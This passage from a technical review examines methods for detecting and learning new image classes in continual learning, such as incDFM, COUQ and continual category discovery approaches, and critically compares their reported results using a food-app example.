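| iNaturalist | 91.5 | 61.3 | 75.3 (ODIN variant) |

On two of the four datasets, DFM performs worse than a score based on classifier outputs, so fitting one subspace per class isn't enough to explain incDFM's lead. DFM's weak results agree with earlier findings, cited in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), that PCA reconstruction errors alone separate new from familiar data poorly.

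The rounds could help by giving incDFM cleaner subspaces to store for later tasks, or by letting the S_new term improve the ranking within the current task. In the test of error propagation, DFM had clean subspaces when it learned from the true new samples, but this closed only about 9 points of the 24-point gap with incDFM on CIFAR-10, and between 1 and 2 points of the 32-point gap on CIFAR-100. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from S_new.

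The 98.2 therefore measures how well incDFM recognises khachapuri after processing a pool with many images of it. The test images were held out from that pool, but incDFM scored them after it had finished its rounds and fitted a subspace to the new class. When a single khachapuri photo arrives alone, there is no S_new, and incDFM has to rely on S_old, as DFM does. The comparison is still fair in that every detector could have used the pool, but the others weren't designed to.

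It is also surprising that the loop gets started on CIFAR-100, because its first round uses the same score as DFM, which has an AUROC of about 65 even with clean subspaces. Either the first picks were much purer than the ranking as a whole, or the mistakes among them were too scattered to do much harm in later rounds.

One round is nearly enough when the new classes look very different from the old ones. In the sequence of eight datasets, from flowers to house numbers, incDFM had an AUROC of 99.9 and DFM 95.0. Each task introduced a whole dataset of 10 to 200 classes, and incDFM fitted a single subspace to all of them. So incDFM can handle several new classes at once if nobody needs to tell them apart and they look unlike anything learned before.

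### How many rounds, and which threshold?

On CIFAR-10, results peaked at about five rounds. Two rounds were 22% better than one, and ten rounds were up to 39.4% better than DFM. These percentages don't fit the main results, because a 39.4% gain on DFM's AUROC of 74.0 would exceed 100. Either the one-round version started lower in this test or the test used a different measure. The percentage selected per round mattered less, although selecting 15% needed more rounds, as one would expect. If each round finds 15% of the new samples still missing, five rounds find 56% of them and ten rounds find 80%.

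The percentile used in the stopping rule had little effect. Lowering it from the 95th to the 75th changed incDFM's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by no more than 1.3 points on three datasets and by 3.8 on CIFAR-100. incDFM's best F1 on CIFAR-10 was 94.6, compared with 84.5 for DFM, a much smaller gap than in AUROC. Rios and colleagues gave DFM an advantage by trying several thresholds and reporting the best result. A deployed model couldn't pick the best threshold this way without labels.

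DFM's score is puzzling, however, because its best result came from a threshold at the 55th percentile of the validation scores. If the validation samples were typical of the old samples in the pool, this threshold would wrongly flag 45% of those old samples as new. In a balanced pool, F1 could then be at most 82, even if DFM found every new sample. So the validation samples were probably not typical, unless the researchers calculated F1 in an unusual way. This matters for incDFM because its stopping rule uses the same validation set.

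### From detection to classification

The table gives the final accuracy of a classifier trained with replay on either the true new samples or the samples that incDFM or DFM flags as new. The first column gives its accuracy when it learns all classes together, without continual learning.

| Dataset | All classes together | True new samples | incDFM | DFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 75.2 |
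| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 75.6 | 77.2 | 74.7 | 46.2 |
| EMNIST | 93.1 | 92.8 | 90.3 | 71.3 |
| iNaturalist | 91.1 | 85.3 | 74.6 | 60.8 |

Except on iNaturalist, the learner given true new samples does about as well as one that learns everything together, so replay largely prevents forgetting. Detection errors put incDFM below the learner given true new samples, but by only 2.0 to 2.5 points on three datasets.

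The loss is 10.7 points on iNaturalist, where detection is also weakest. A phylum contains very different organisms (frogs and eagles are both chordates), so a single subspace may describe it poorly. This can't be the whole explanation, because incDFM handles the broad CIFAR-100 classes well even though they are also varied.

All of this depends on the backbone. Rios and colleagues also tried fine-tuning it continually with replay, which worked less well for incDFM and for the other detectors on average. This makes sense because stored subspaces can become outdated, just as stored class averages do. Their detailed figures come from a one-time test of whether the detectors could tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. incDFM scored between 99.3 and 99.9 with every backbone, so the test was too easy to show a difference.

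The frozen backbone may also make the new classes easier to separate than they would be in practice. ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of animals and objects as CIFAR-100, so the backbone has already learned features from photos similar to those of classes that are new to the detector. A food app might not have this advantage with a regional dish that rarely appears in photo collections.

### When old samples outnumber new ones

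In the CIFAR-10 test with up to four old samples per new one, every detector's AUPR for the new class fell, partly because the chance level fell too.

How much of the drop is arithmetic? Suppose a detector flags 1,000 samples in a balanced pool, of which 635 are new and 365 old, so its precision is 63.5%. With four times as many old samples, the same threshold flags 635 new samples and 1,460 old ones, and precision falls to 30.3%. In general, a precision of p in a balanced pool becomes

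p / (p + k(1 − p))

with k old samples per new one. AUPR is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and the formula curves upwards for k > 1. The average after the change is therefore at least as high as the formula's value for the old average. This gives a minimum AUPR for a detector whose ability hasn't changed, which the last column shows for k = 4.

| Detector | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 | 4:1 | Minimum at 4:1 if ability is unchanged |
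|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| incDFM | 98.2 | 97.0 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| DFM | 72.1 | 56.6 | 49.3 | 44.2 | 39.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 72.2 | 59.5 | 52.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| ODIN variant | 79.7 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 45.1 | 49.5 |
| Softmax | 63.5 | 46.2 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 30.3 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 20.0 | – |

The change in the ratio could account for Softmax's whole drop, which seems large next to incDFM's, because its score of 34.6 is above the minimum of 30.3. The same is true of DFM and Mahalanobis distance. Only the ODIN variant falls below its minimum, so it got worse at separating old from new samples. Its mistakes on earlier tasks may have compounded as more old samples entered the flagged data.

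The figures show that incDFM started far ahead of the other detectors and kept working at a 4:1 ratio of old to new samples. They don't establish the stronger conclusion Rios and colleagues draw, that incDFM is much more robust to imbalance, because a nearly perfect detector produces few extra false alarms when old samples are added. The test also doesn't reach the ratios at which the loop seems most likely to fail. In a food app where 98% of uploads show known dishes, for example, there would be 49 old photos for each new one.

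### Conditions and independent evidence

In all of these experiments, the pool contains one new class or one new dataset. The loop has no good way to handle a pool that contains neither, and a real app would probably receive many such pools. About 5% of the old samples would still score above the 95th percentile, and incDFM would select some of them, fit a subspace and register a new class.

If two new dishes arrive together, the classifier learns both under the same label. Rios and colleagues themselves later described tests with a single new class as a "trivialized case". When several classes arrived at once in the COUQ experiments, incDFM did no better than DFM. incDFM also needs its data in announced batches, because the loop compares the samples in a pool with one another, and it assumes that old classes don't drift, since a stored subspace never changes.

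No independent group appears to have published a replication of incDFM. Rios and colleagues, who include most of its designers, ran it again for COUQ and found that it still performed well with one new class per task. Outside evidence so far concerns only the reconstruction error. *CND-IDS* (2025) used a PCA-based detector to find attacks in network traffic over a sequence of tasks. On attacks it hadn't yet encountered, it scored on average 2.63 times as high as ADCN and 1.60 times as high as LwF, two continual learning methods. This suggests that PCA-based detection can work outside image classification, but the study didn't test whether a detector can build up a new class from its own first guesses.

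## What changes when several new classes arrive at once?

If the food app's users start uploading khachapuri and khinkali (Georgian dumplings) in the same month, incDFM fits one subspace to both and the app learns them as a single dish. In CONCLAD, Rios and colleagues call this "collapse" and argue that it also makes new classes harder to detect. They instead give each new class its own subspace. The detector then has to determine how many new classes there are and which one each suspected new sample belongs to.

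### Why one subspace is not enough

Suppose photos of two new dishes are described by three features. Khachapuri photos lie along the line (x, 4, 0) and khinkali photos along the line (0, −4, z), with x and z between −3 and 3. If PCA keeps one direction for both dishes together, it picks the second feature, because the gap between the dishes is the largest source of variation. A khachapuri photo at (2, 4, 0) then has an error of 2, which is its distance from the shared subspace. A ramen photo at (1, 0, 1), halfway between the two new dishes, has an error of only 1.4, so it seems to fit the "new class" better than the khachapuri photo. Keeping more directions doesn't solve this, because with all three the subspace fills the whole feature space and every photo has an error of 0. With one subspace per dish, the khachapuri photo has an error of 0 for its own dish, while the ramen photo has an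 error of 4.1 for both.

Once incDFM stores the shared subspace as an old class, it can also hide a third new dish that falls between khachapuri and khinkali.

In the COUQ experiments, where each pool contained two to five new classes, Rios and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 71.1 for incDFM and 71.3 for DFM, which selects all new samples in one pass. incDFM's repeated rounds therefore brought no benefit on average. On the 20 broad CIFAR-100 classes, incDFM had led DFM by 95.4 to 63.8 with one new class per task, but with three it led by only 74.6 to 73.5. This near tie is less certain because CONCLAD reports only 62.2 for DFM on the same dataset with the same backbone, although the two papers report identical DFM scores on the other three datasets they share.

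A single subspace can still work if the new classes look very different from the old ones, as in incDFM's sequence of eight datasets. The problem arises when old and new classes are the same general kind of thing, such as dishes.

*The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) describes a continual learner that stores one probability density per task, covering all of that task's classes, and uses it to detect unseen classes. On CIFAR-100, with 5 classes per task, its AUROC was 85.7, compared with 88.7 for a variant of Mahalanobis distance that models each class separately. On ImageNet-R, with 20 classes per task, the gap was much wider, at 66.0 against 76.8. These results suggest that merging classes makes detection worse, but they don't prove it, because the two scoring methods also differ in other ways.

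### One subspace for each new class

COUQ, CONCLAD and CUAL, all from late 2024, use the same basic method. COUQ is the fullest account, covering both detection and classification, with and without human labels. CONCLAD covers only detection, and CUAL covers only classification. Both are short NeurIPS workshop papers by Rios and colleagues. The three papers share most of their authors, as well as datasets, backbones and some results, so they count as one body of evidence.

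The method extends the incDFM loop with a mapper, a component that assigns each suspected new sample to one of the new classes. It works as follows:

1. Measure each sample's distance (FRE) from the nearest old class. In CONCLAD, samples count as suspected new if they score more than two standard deviations above the average of a validation set of old samples.
2. Set up the mapper. Without human labels, this is k-means clustering of the suspected samples. With them, a human labels a few suspected samples and a small classifier learns from these to assign the rest.
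3. Fit a separate subspace to each new class.
4. Score each sample u by S(u) = min_j FRE_j(u) / FRE_m(u), where j runs over the old classes and m is the new class that the mapper picks for u.
5. Give pseudo-labels to the highest-scoring 20% of the suspected samples in each new class. If any of the label budget is left, ask a human about some of the others.
6. Refit the subspaces, retrain the mapper and return to step 4, until no unselected sample scores above the threshold.

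As in incDFM, the final subspaces then join the stored ones.

Choosing the top samples within each class, instead of across the whole pool, prevents one very unusual dish from filling the whole selection. The mapper has outputs only for new classes, so it also assigns the ramen photos to a new dish. This does little harm as long as their scores are low enough to exclude them. For example, a ramen photo at distance 1 from the ramen subspace and 6 from the khachapuri subspace scores 0.17.

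However, the mapper can now assign a photo to the wrong new class, which wasn't possible when there was only one. A khachapuri photo that is 5 away from the nearest known dish and 2 from the khachapuri subspace scores 2.5. If the mapper assigns it to khinkali, whose subspace is 8 away, it scores 0.63 and appears to belong to an old class.

The version with human labels can also miss a class at first. If five new dishes are equally common and the human labels ten randomly chosen photos of them, there is only a 52% chance that all five dishes appear. If a dish is missing, the mapper would assign its photos to one of the others. Rios and colleagues acknowledge in CONCLAD that the first round may not find every class, and they leave the rest to later rounds.

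Active learning research studies which samples a human should label when labels are scarce. CONCLAD picks the samples whose scores S are closest to the threshold T between old and new classes, ranking them by 1/(S − T)². With a threshold of 1.2, a photo that scores 1.3 would go to the human before one that scores 2.5 or 0.17. By default, COUQ splits the labeling budget equally between such ambiguous samples and those it classifies as new with high confidence.

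### How well does it detect new classes?

Rios and colleagues tested COUQ on five datasets: 50 classes from ImageNet-21K, scene photos (Places), satellite images (EuroSAT), 20 plant species, and the 20 broad CIFAR-100 classes. Except for CIFAR-100, they chose classes that don't appear in the ImageNet data used to pre-train the backbones, which makes the test more realistic than incDFM's. Each pool had two old samples per new one. The three frozen backbones were ResNet50 and two vision transformers, the larger ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five datasets.

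| Method | Share of pool labelled | ResNet50 | ViT-B | ViT-S | All backbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUQ with human labels | 1.25% | 88.2 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 84.7 |
| COUQ without labels | 0 | 86.2 | 76.4 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| DFM | 0 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| incDFM | 0 | 74.2 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 71.1 |
| Entropy with replay | 1.25% | 63.9 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 58.2 |

A budget of 1.25% would be about 37 photos in the food app's pool of 3,000. With ResNet50, these labels add only 2 points to what COUQ achieves with clustering alone, but with the vision transformers they add more than 7.

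Even the unlabelled version of COUQ beats the competing methods in 13 of the 15 combinations of dataset and backbone, though Rios and colleagues say it does so in every experiment. Both exceptions used ViT-B. On EuroSAT, incDFM scored 91.9 and unlabelled COUQ 86.3, and on plants, DFM was slightly ahead. With the same backbone, incDFM beat DFM by 11 points on EuroSAT but trailed it by 17 on the ImageNet-21K subset. So when several new classes arrive together, incDFM's repeated rounds can greatly improve or worsen its results.

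COUQ's 26-point lead over entropy is probably inflated. Rios and colleagues measured AUROC after each method had learned from the pool. Once a classifier has trained on khachapuri, its entropy for khachapuri photos should fall, so learning the new dishes better makes them look less novel. COUQ doesn't have this problem, because its novelty score rises when a photo is close to a newly learned class. A fairer test would score each photo by the total probability that the updated classifier gives to the new classes.

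The entropy baseline also did much better in CONCLAD than in COUQ. On the ImageNet-21K subset with ResNet50, Rios and colleagues report a score of 79.4 in CONCLAD, with half the labels, and 65.0 in COUQ. On EuroSAT, the scores are 86.0 and 77.4. In CONCLAD they let the baseline use their own rule for ambiguous samples because it gave better results, which may explain part of the difference. The new method still leads on the ImageNet-21K subset, but by 17 points instead of 33.

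### Which samples are worth a label?

Rios and colleagues compared several ways of using the 1.25% labeling budget in COUQ, all with ResNet50. The table shows the AUROC for each, and for the version without labels.

| Samples that the human labels | ImageNet-21K subset | EuroSAT | Plants | CIFAR-100 | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous and confidently new (default) | 98.0 | 99.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 88.2 |
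| Random | 97.7 | 99.0 | 75.4 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 86.3 |
| Most novel | 96.7 | 96.5 | 71.0 | 81.9 | 70.2 | 83.3 |
| None | 93.9 | 96.7 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| Default, without pseudo-labels | 92.6 | 91.8 | 63.8 | 74.5 | 64.6 | 77.5 |

The reported benefit of the default over random selection is 2.9 points, but the averages differ by only 1.9. Almost all of that difference comes from the plant dataset, where the default gains 8.0 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 on the other four datasets.

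The plant result depends on very few labels. Some of the species have little more than 140 images. A pool with three such species and twice as many images from old classes would have about 1,260 images, so the budget would allow only 16 labels. A few lucky or unlucky picks could change the result noticeably, and the table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

CONCLAD reports a similar comparison on four of the datasets, where labelling ambiguous samples beat labelling random ones by 3.9 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from the ImageNet-21K subset and the plants. The two papers' results conflict on labelling the most novel samples, which was 1.5 points better than random selection in CONCLAD and 3.0 points worse in COUQ. The default method's scores on plants also differ, at 73.6 in CONCLAD and 83.4 in COUQ, with the same backbone and budget. This might be because COUQ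 includes confidently new samples. But the gap of almost 10 points between two versions of one method is larger than the benefit either paper reports from choosing samples well.

More surprisingly, labelling random samples does no better than using no labels (86.3 and 86.2), and labelling the most novel samples does worse. This may be because the versions with and without labels use different mappers. K-means works from all the suspected samples, while the small classifier starts from a handful of labelled ones. If the most novel photos all show khinkali, the classifier starts with no output for khachapuri. Combining clustering with labels might therefore work better than either alone.

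Pseudo-labels matter far more for detection than the choice of samples. Without them, the default method drops by 10.7 points and scores well below the version that uses pseudo-labels and no human labels. A subspace fitted to three or four labelled photos describes a dish poorly, so even imperfect pseudo-labels help because they add many more examples. Repeating the rounds also helps, since using the whole labelling budget and assigning all pseudo-labels in one pass lowers AUROC to 80.0.

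### How accurate is the resulting classifier?

For classification, Rios and colleagues used larger budgets of 2.5 to 5%. COUQ's accuracy averaged 65.7% across all datasets and backbones, compared with 77.0% for a learner given every sample's true label. The next table shows the separate effects of choosing samples and pseudo-labelling, again with ResNet50.

| Dataset | All true labels | COUQ's choice, with pseudo-labels | Random choice, with pseudo-labels | COUQ's choice, no pseudo-labels | Random choice, no pseudo-labels |
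|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K subset | 92.4 | 84.4 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| EuroSAT | 98.0 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 92.5 |
| Plants | 87.4 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 45.2 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 76.5 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| Places | 63.3 | 53.9 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 42.1 |
| Average | 83.5 | 73.6 | 70.2 | 65.2 | 62.8 |

A learner with labels for a few randomly chosen samples scores 20.7 points lower than one with all the labels, and COUQ closes about half of that gap. Pseudo-labelling contributes more than the choice of which samples to label. When the samples are chosen at random, it adds 7.4 points on average, but a 24-point gain on plants raises that average considerably, and the average gain on the other datasets is 3.2 points.

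The case for choosing samples carefully is somewhat stronger here than for detection. With pseudo-labels, COUQ's choice of samples adds 3.4 points, mostly on the ImageNet-21K subset and Places. It adds nothing on the plants dataset, where most of the benefit in detection came from.

Standard active learning rules did no better than choosing samples to label at random. Without pseudo-labels, random selection gave an average accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 56.9% for selecting the samples with the highest entropy and 62.7% for selecting those with the smallest margin between the top two probabilities. One likely reason is that old samples make up two-thirds of each pool. Unusual old samples can also produce uncertain predictions, and labeling them doesn't help the classifier learn the new classes.

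### How many new classes are there?

K-means requires the number of clusters, k, to be set in advance. Rios and colleagues stress that the number of new classes in a pool is unknown in deployment, yet the main text of COUQ gives no rule for setting k. If they set k to the true number, the unlabelled version used information that a deployed model wouldn't have.

AUROC may not reveal a wrong k. If k is 1, the method uses a single subspace again. If k is too large, it might split khachapuri into whole breads and slices. A subspace would still fit each group well, so the detector could flag both as new, but the app would learn two dishes instead of one. COUQ's accuracy results all rely on human labels, so they don't show how often the unlabelled version would make this mistake.

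*Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* assumes that the number of new classes is known. *Freeze and Cluster* (2025), a paper on category discovery, estimates the number using what the model has learned about the old classes.

With human labels, the number of new classes comes from the names people give, although somebody still has to decide when a name should become a separate class. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning* (2025), a new class joins the known ones only once the human has labelled a set number of its samples. The paper's pools also contain images that nobody wants the model to learn. COUQ has no category for such images, so if users uploaded hundreds of screenshots along with photos of their meals, it would presumably use labels on the screenshots and might add "screenshot" as a new class of dish.

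### Other ways to learn from a few labels

*Few-Shot Continual Active Learning by a Robot* (Ayub and Fendley, 2022) tackled mixed pools before the Intel papers. Its method, GBCL, describes each class with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the features of its labelled samples. If a new sample of a class doesn't fit the existing Gaussians, GBCL adds another, so a varied class gets a more detailed description. For replay, it draws artificial feature vectors from the Gaussians, so it needs no stored images. It selects objects for labelling when its predictions for them have high entropy or change with the viewing angle.

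Ayub and Fendley tested GBCL on CORe-50, a dataset of household objects filmed from many angles. At each step the model received five objects and could request a label for one. It had encountered all ten classes after 15 steps, compared with 22 when the object was chosen at random. They also ran it on Pepper, a humanoid robot, with 240 objects in 20 classes over eight weeks. After 80 steps Pepper had learned all 20 classes and recognised 76.5% of a separate set of test objects, rising to 88.3% after 240 steps. The experimenter acted as the user, and all labels were correct.

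GBCL did poorly in the COUQ comparison. Its accuracy was 60.0% with ResNet50, lower than random selection with plain replay, and averaged 51.5% over all backbones. But the conditions didn't suit it. One question per five objects is a budget of 20%, and objects not chosen for labelling stay available for later steps, so GBCL mainly sets the order in which a human labels objects. It also learns only from labelled samples, a serious disadvantage when at least 95% of the pool is unlabelled. And because the COUQ datasets consist of single images, GBCL couldn't compare viewing angles.

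Much of the other research on active continual learning avoids the mixing problem. In *Active Learning for Continual Learning* (2025), the classes of different tasks never overlap, so every sample in the pool belongs to a new class. *TypiCore* (2026) applies active learning to time series, but each pool contains only the current task's data. These methods have to choose informative samples, but they don't risk using their labeling budget on samples from old classes.

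*Should Pseudo-Labels Share Mini-Batches with Labeled Examples?* (2026), a later study, takes a different approach to keeping pseudo-labels clean. It accepts a pseudo-label only if the sample lies closer to two labelled examples of the class than to the nearest labelled example outside it. In the food app, a photo could be pseudo-labelled as khachapuri only if it were closer to two labelled khachapuri photos than to any labelled photo of another dish, such as cheese pizza. The method also caps the share of pseudo-labelled samples in training so that they don't outweigh the human labels. COUQ's rule is laxer because it pseudo-labels the top 20% of the suspected samples in each class, even when the best ones are poor.

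Strict rules for flagging new classes can miss many new examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (2026) looks for new intents, the purposes behind users' messages, over successive phases. Its system treats a message as new only if it passes several tests. Over three phases, 74% to 88% of the messages it flagged were new, but it found only 39% to 61% of the new messages. K-means with 16 clusters achieved a similar balance of precision and recall, so the extra tests may do more to reduce false alarms than to improve detection overall.

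*OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) also combines discovering unknown classes with class-incremental learning. Its accuracy over four rounds ranged from 65.87% to 82.54%, but these figures cannot be compared with COUQ's because the data and rules differ.

The Intel papers assume that old classes don't drift, and Rios and colleagues call the combination of new classes with changes in noise or lighting an open problem. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this combination. It uses photos from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, in which new species appear alongside new behaviours, lighting and weather. A system has to identify the kind of novelty, because a new species requires a new class, while a zebra at dusk requires only more varied training images of zebras. On many of these kinds of change, the paper's system outperformed a baseline that ignores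 novelty.

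## How do category discovery methods keep old classes from absorbing new ones?

In continual generalized category discovery (C-GCD), the food app gets no labels after its first training. Most methods for this setting train one classifier, with outputs for old and new classes, on the whole pool rather than giving each photo a novelty score. The main danger is that the classifier assigns photos of new dishes to old classes.

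### From new classes only to mixed pools

*Proxy Anchor-based Unsupervised Learning for Continuous Generalized Category Discovery* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2023) sorts earlier settings by what the learner knows in advance. In class-incremental novel class discovery, which Roy and colleagues studied in 2022 with a method called FRoST, every unlabelled sample belongs to a new class and the learner knows how many new classes there are. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues allowed unlabelled samples from old classes too, but their method needs to know what share of the samples is new. Kim, Suh and colleagues don't assume either kind of prior knowledge, although they describe their setup as a single step of adding classes.

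*MetaGCD* (Wu, Chi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name C-GCD. It uses the labelled classes to simulate later sessions and trains the model on them before the real ones begin. Ma and colleagues then made the task longer, with half of all classes arriving unlabelled over five or ten sessions, and most later papers use their benchmark.

Every pool in that benchmark contains every class learned so far. *Incremental Generalized Category Discovery* (2023) argues that leaving out some old classes is more realistic, and also provides some labelled data at each stage. *Category Adaptation Meets Projected Distillation in Generalized Continual Category Discovery* (2023) likewise mixes labelled and unlabelled data in every task.

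Rios and colleagues state in COUQ that earlier work had handled mixed data of this kind only outside continual learning, but at least three of these papers, from 2022 and 2023, had already handled it within continual learning.

### Scoring classes that have no names

A discovered class has a number but no name, so output 51 could stand for khachapuri or khinkali. Researchers therefore pair outputs with true classes one to one, in whichever way gives the highest accuracy:

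ACC = max_p (1/M) Σ_i 1[y_i = p(ŷ_i)]

Here M is the number of test samples, y_i is the true class of sample i, ŷ_i is the output the model chose, and p is a pairing. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best pairing.

This matching is fair to a pure clustering method, because its outputs are interchangeable. A classifier's old outputs aren't, because training on labels has linked one of them to pizza. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, show that the matching can break this link and count errors as successes. In their example, an old class has 7 correct predictions and a new class has 5. The old output also receives 46 samples of the new class, and the new output receives 44 samples of the old one. The best pairing swaps the two outputs, which raises the number of "correct" predictions from 12 to 90. In the app,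 46 khachapuri photos labeled as pizza would be counted as correct.

A swap or a longer chain of reassignments raises measured accuracy whenever it turns more errors into correct predictions than the reverse. Wang and colleagues' alternative keeps the old outputs fixed and matches only new outputs with new classes. Mistaking an old class for a new one, or a new class for an old one, then always counts as an error.

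The effect of the stricter rule depends on the dataset. On Herbarium 19, a collection of plant specimens in 683 classes, it lowers the new-class accuracy of one version of SimGCD from 38.3% to 12.6%, and that version drops from second to last among seven configurations. On CIFAR-100, six of the seven don't change and the other loses 2.1 points. On CUB, a set of bird photos in 200 classes that C-GCD papers also use, no configuration loses more than 2.0 points.

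So the CIFAR-100 results below are probably not badly inflated, but Wang and colleagues tested only one round of discovery, with labels for 80 of the 100 classes. The formula that Ma and colleagues use over several sessions allows outputs to be paired with classes again after each session. If output 51 means khachapuri after the first session and khinkali after the second, a user would notice the change, but it wouldn't lower the measured accuracy.

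### How pseudo-labels drift

Many C-GCD methods train the classifier on its own predictions. Ma and colleagues' version predicts the class of one altered copy of a photo, sharpens that prediction, and uses it as the target for another copy. Sharpening halves the softmax temperature, which squares the odds. Suppose the classifier gives a khachapuri photo 60% for pizza and 40% for the new class. The odds of 1.5 become 2.25, so the target is 69% pizza. When the prediction reaches 69%, the next target is 84%, so the prediction drifts towards pizza although the model has learned nothing more about the photo.

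Models usually favor old classes because they learned them from labeled data. Ma and colleagues found that after the first session on CIFAR-100, a model without their correction assigned 63% of new-class test images to old classes, compared with 10% for a model with it. The corrected model's accuracy on new classes was still only 56%, so most of its remaining errors on these images confused new classes with one another.

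### Splitting the pool before clustering

Kim, Suh and colleagues try to separate samples of old classes from samples of new ones before assigning any pseudo-labels. During the first training, each class gets a proxy anchor, a learned vector that attracts the features of its own class and repels those of the others. When a pool of samples arrives, the method measures each sample's cosine similarity to its nearest anchor. It treats samples with a similarity of zero or above as old and the rest as new.

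This first split is rough, since many old and new samples score close to zero. The method trains a small network to tell old from new, using only the samples with the highest and lowest scores, where the first split is most likely to be right. It then relabels the samples, selects a larger set whose labels look correct, and trains the network again. Finally, the previous model labels the samples classified as old, and a clustering algorithm groups those classified as new.

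If the split wrongly groups a khachapuri photo with the old classes, the photo gets its pseudo-label from a model that has no output for khachapuri. The model therefore labels it as an old class, which is the error the method is meant to prevent.

On photos of 120 dog breeds, with old and new breeds mixed, the proxy-anchor method reached 76.2% accuracy on old classes and 30.0% on new ones. DRNCD, which was designed for pools of new classes only, reached 10.3% on old classes and 63.4% on new ones. Splitting the pool protected old classes well, but the proxy-anchor method was much less accurate than DRNCD on new ones. On CUB, the proxy-anchor method was more accurate than DRNCD on both, with 58.8% on old classes and 40.9% on new ones.

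### Rebalancing the classifier

Happy, a method by Ma and colleagues, keeps the pool undivided and changes what the classifier learns from it. It first runs k-means on the pool, with one cluster for every old and new class. It then uses the cluster centres least similar to the old classes' weight vectors as the starting weights for the new classes.

It also replaces the regularisation term that favours old classes by spreading predictions evenly over all classes. Happy treats the old classes as one group and the new classes as another. If p_old and p_new are the average probabilities of the two groups in a batch, training minimises

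p_old log p_old + p_new log p_new

which is lowest when each group gets half. Two similar terms spread the probability within each group. With 50 old classes and 10 new ones, the new classes are now pulled towards a joint share of 50% instead of 17%.

On CIFAR-100, this pull raises average accuracy from 60.6% to 69.0% at the chosen strength, but at five times that strength accuracy is only 59.2%. Ma and colleagues also replaced the even split with the true shares of old and new samples. Surprisingly, this made the results worse, because the model then classified too many samples as new. They attribute this to the gap in confidence between old and new classes.

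To limit forgetting, Happy stores the average feature vector of each old class, called a prototype, and samples artificial features around it. The classifier trains on these instead of old photos. Happy samples more often from classes whose prototypes resemble many others, so pizza would appear in training more often than a dish that looks unlike the rest. A distillation term also keeps the updated features close to those of the previous model.

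The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over five sessions.

| Training | Old classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training only | 58.7 | 2.0 |
| With prototypes and distillation only | 66.3 | 2.0 |
| With rebalancing and k-means start | 67.4 | 16.4 |
| Same, plus prototypes | 70.0 | 47.9 |
| Same, plus distillation | 71.8 | 51.4 |

The prototypes are meant to protect old classes, but they also produce the biggest gain for new ones. They add more than 31 points when combined with rebalancing, though they don't help new classes on their own. Ma and colleagues argue that keeping the old classes intact preserves general features, which also help to cluster the new ones.

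For discovered classes, the prototypes are computed from the model's own predictions. If the model has wrongly assigned some ramen photos to class 51, that class's prototype will be inaccurate too, and every later session will train the classifier on the error.

### Giving each class the right spread

VB-CGCD, which Dai and Chauhan propose in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, freezes the backbone after initial training and describes each class by a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and covariance. It assigns each photo to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance.

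For each pool, k-means first assigns provisional labels, and the method fits a Gaussian to each provisional new class. It then reassigns every photo using both these Gaussians and the stored Gaussians of the old classes. A ramen photo that k-means grouped with khachapuri will often be closer to the stored ramen class, so it is reassigned to that class. The method then refits the new classes with the corrected labels.

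Which class absorbs the other depends on how spread out each one is. Suppose the app uses a single feature, on which ramen has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and khachapuri has a mean of 4. It assigns each photo to the class with the smallest squared distance divided by that class's variance. For a ramen photo at 1.5, the distance to ramen is 2.25. If khachapuri also has a variance of 1, the distance to khachapuri is 6.25 and the app labels the photo correctly. If khachapuri has a variance of 4, that distance falls to 1.56 and the app labels the photo khachapuri. The opposite error can happen when khachapuri has a variance of 0.25. A khachapuri photo at 2.5 is then 9 from its own class and 6.25 from ramen, so the app labels it ramen.

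Dai and Chauhan report that the new classes' covariances grow during fitting, and that old-class accuracy falls once they exceed the old classes' covariances. They therefore stop fitting when the determinants of the old and new classes' covariance matrices are about equal. After five sessions on CIFAR-100, this rule raises old-class accuracy from 77.6% to 81.8% and lowers new-class accuracy from 79.0% to 75.7%. Overall accuracy rises from 77.7% to 81.2% because there are nine times as many old classes as new ones by then.

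Skipping the reassignment of photos lowers overall accuracy by only about 1 point on CIFAR-100 and 3 points on CUB. Fitting the Gaussians with variational inference matters much more. This method gives little weight to samples that fit a class poorly, so stray ramen photos barely move the khachapuri class. Replacing it with plain averages and covariances lowers overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.9%.

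### Reserving room for new classes

*GOAL* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2026) assigns every class, including future ones, a fixed direction in feature space before any new class arrives. Every pair of directions is separated by the same angle. For K classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and just over 90 degrees for 100.

In the first training session, GOAL moves labelled photos towards the directions of their classes. In later sessions, it selects the 70% of the pool that the classifier is most confident about, clusters these samples, and moves each cluster towards an unused direction. A new class such as khachapuri can then take its own direction without displacing an old class such as pizza.

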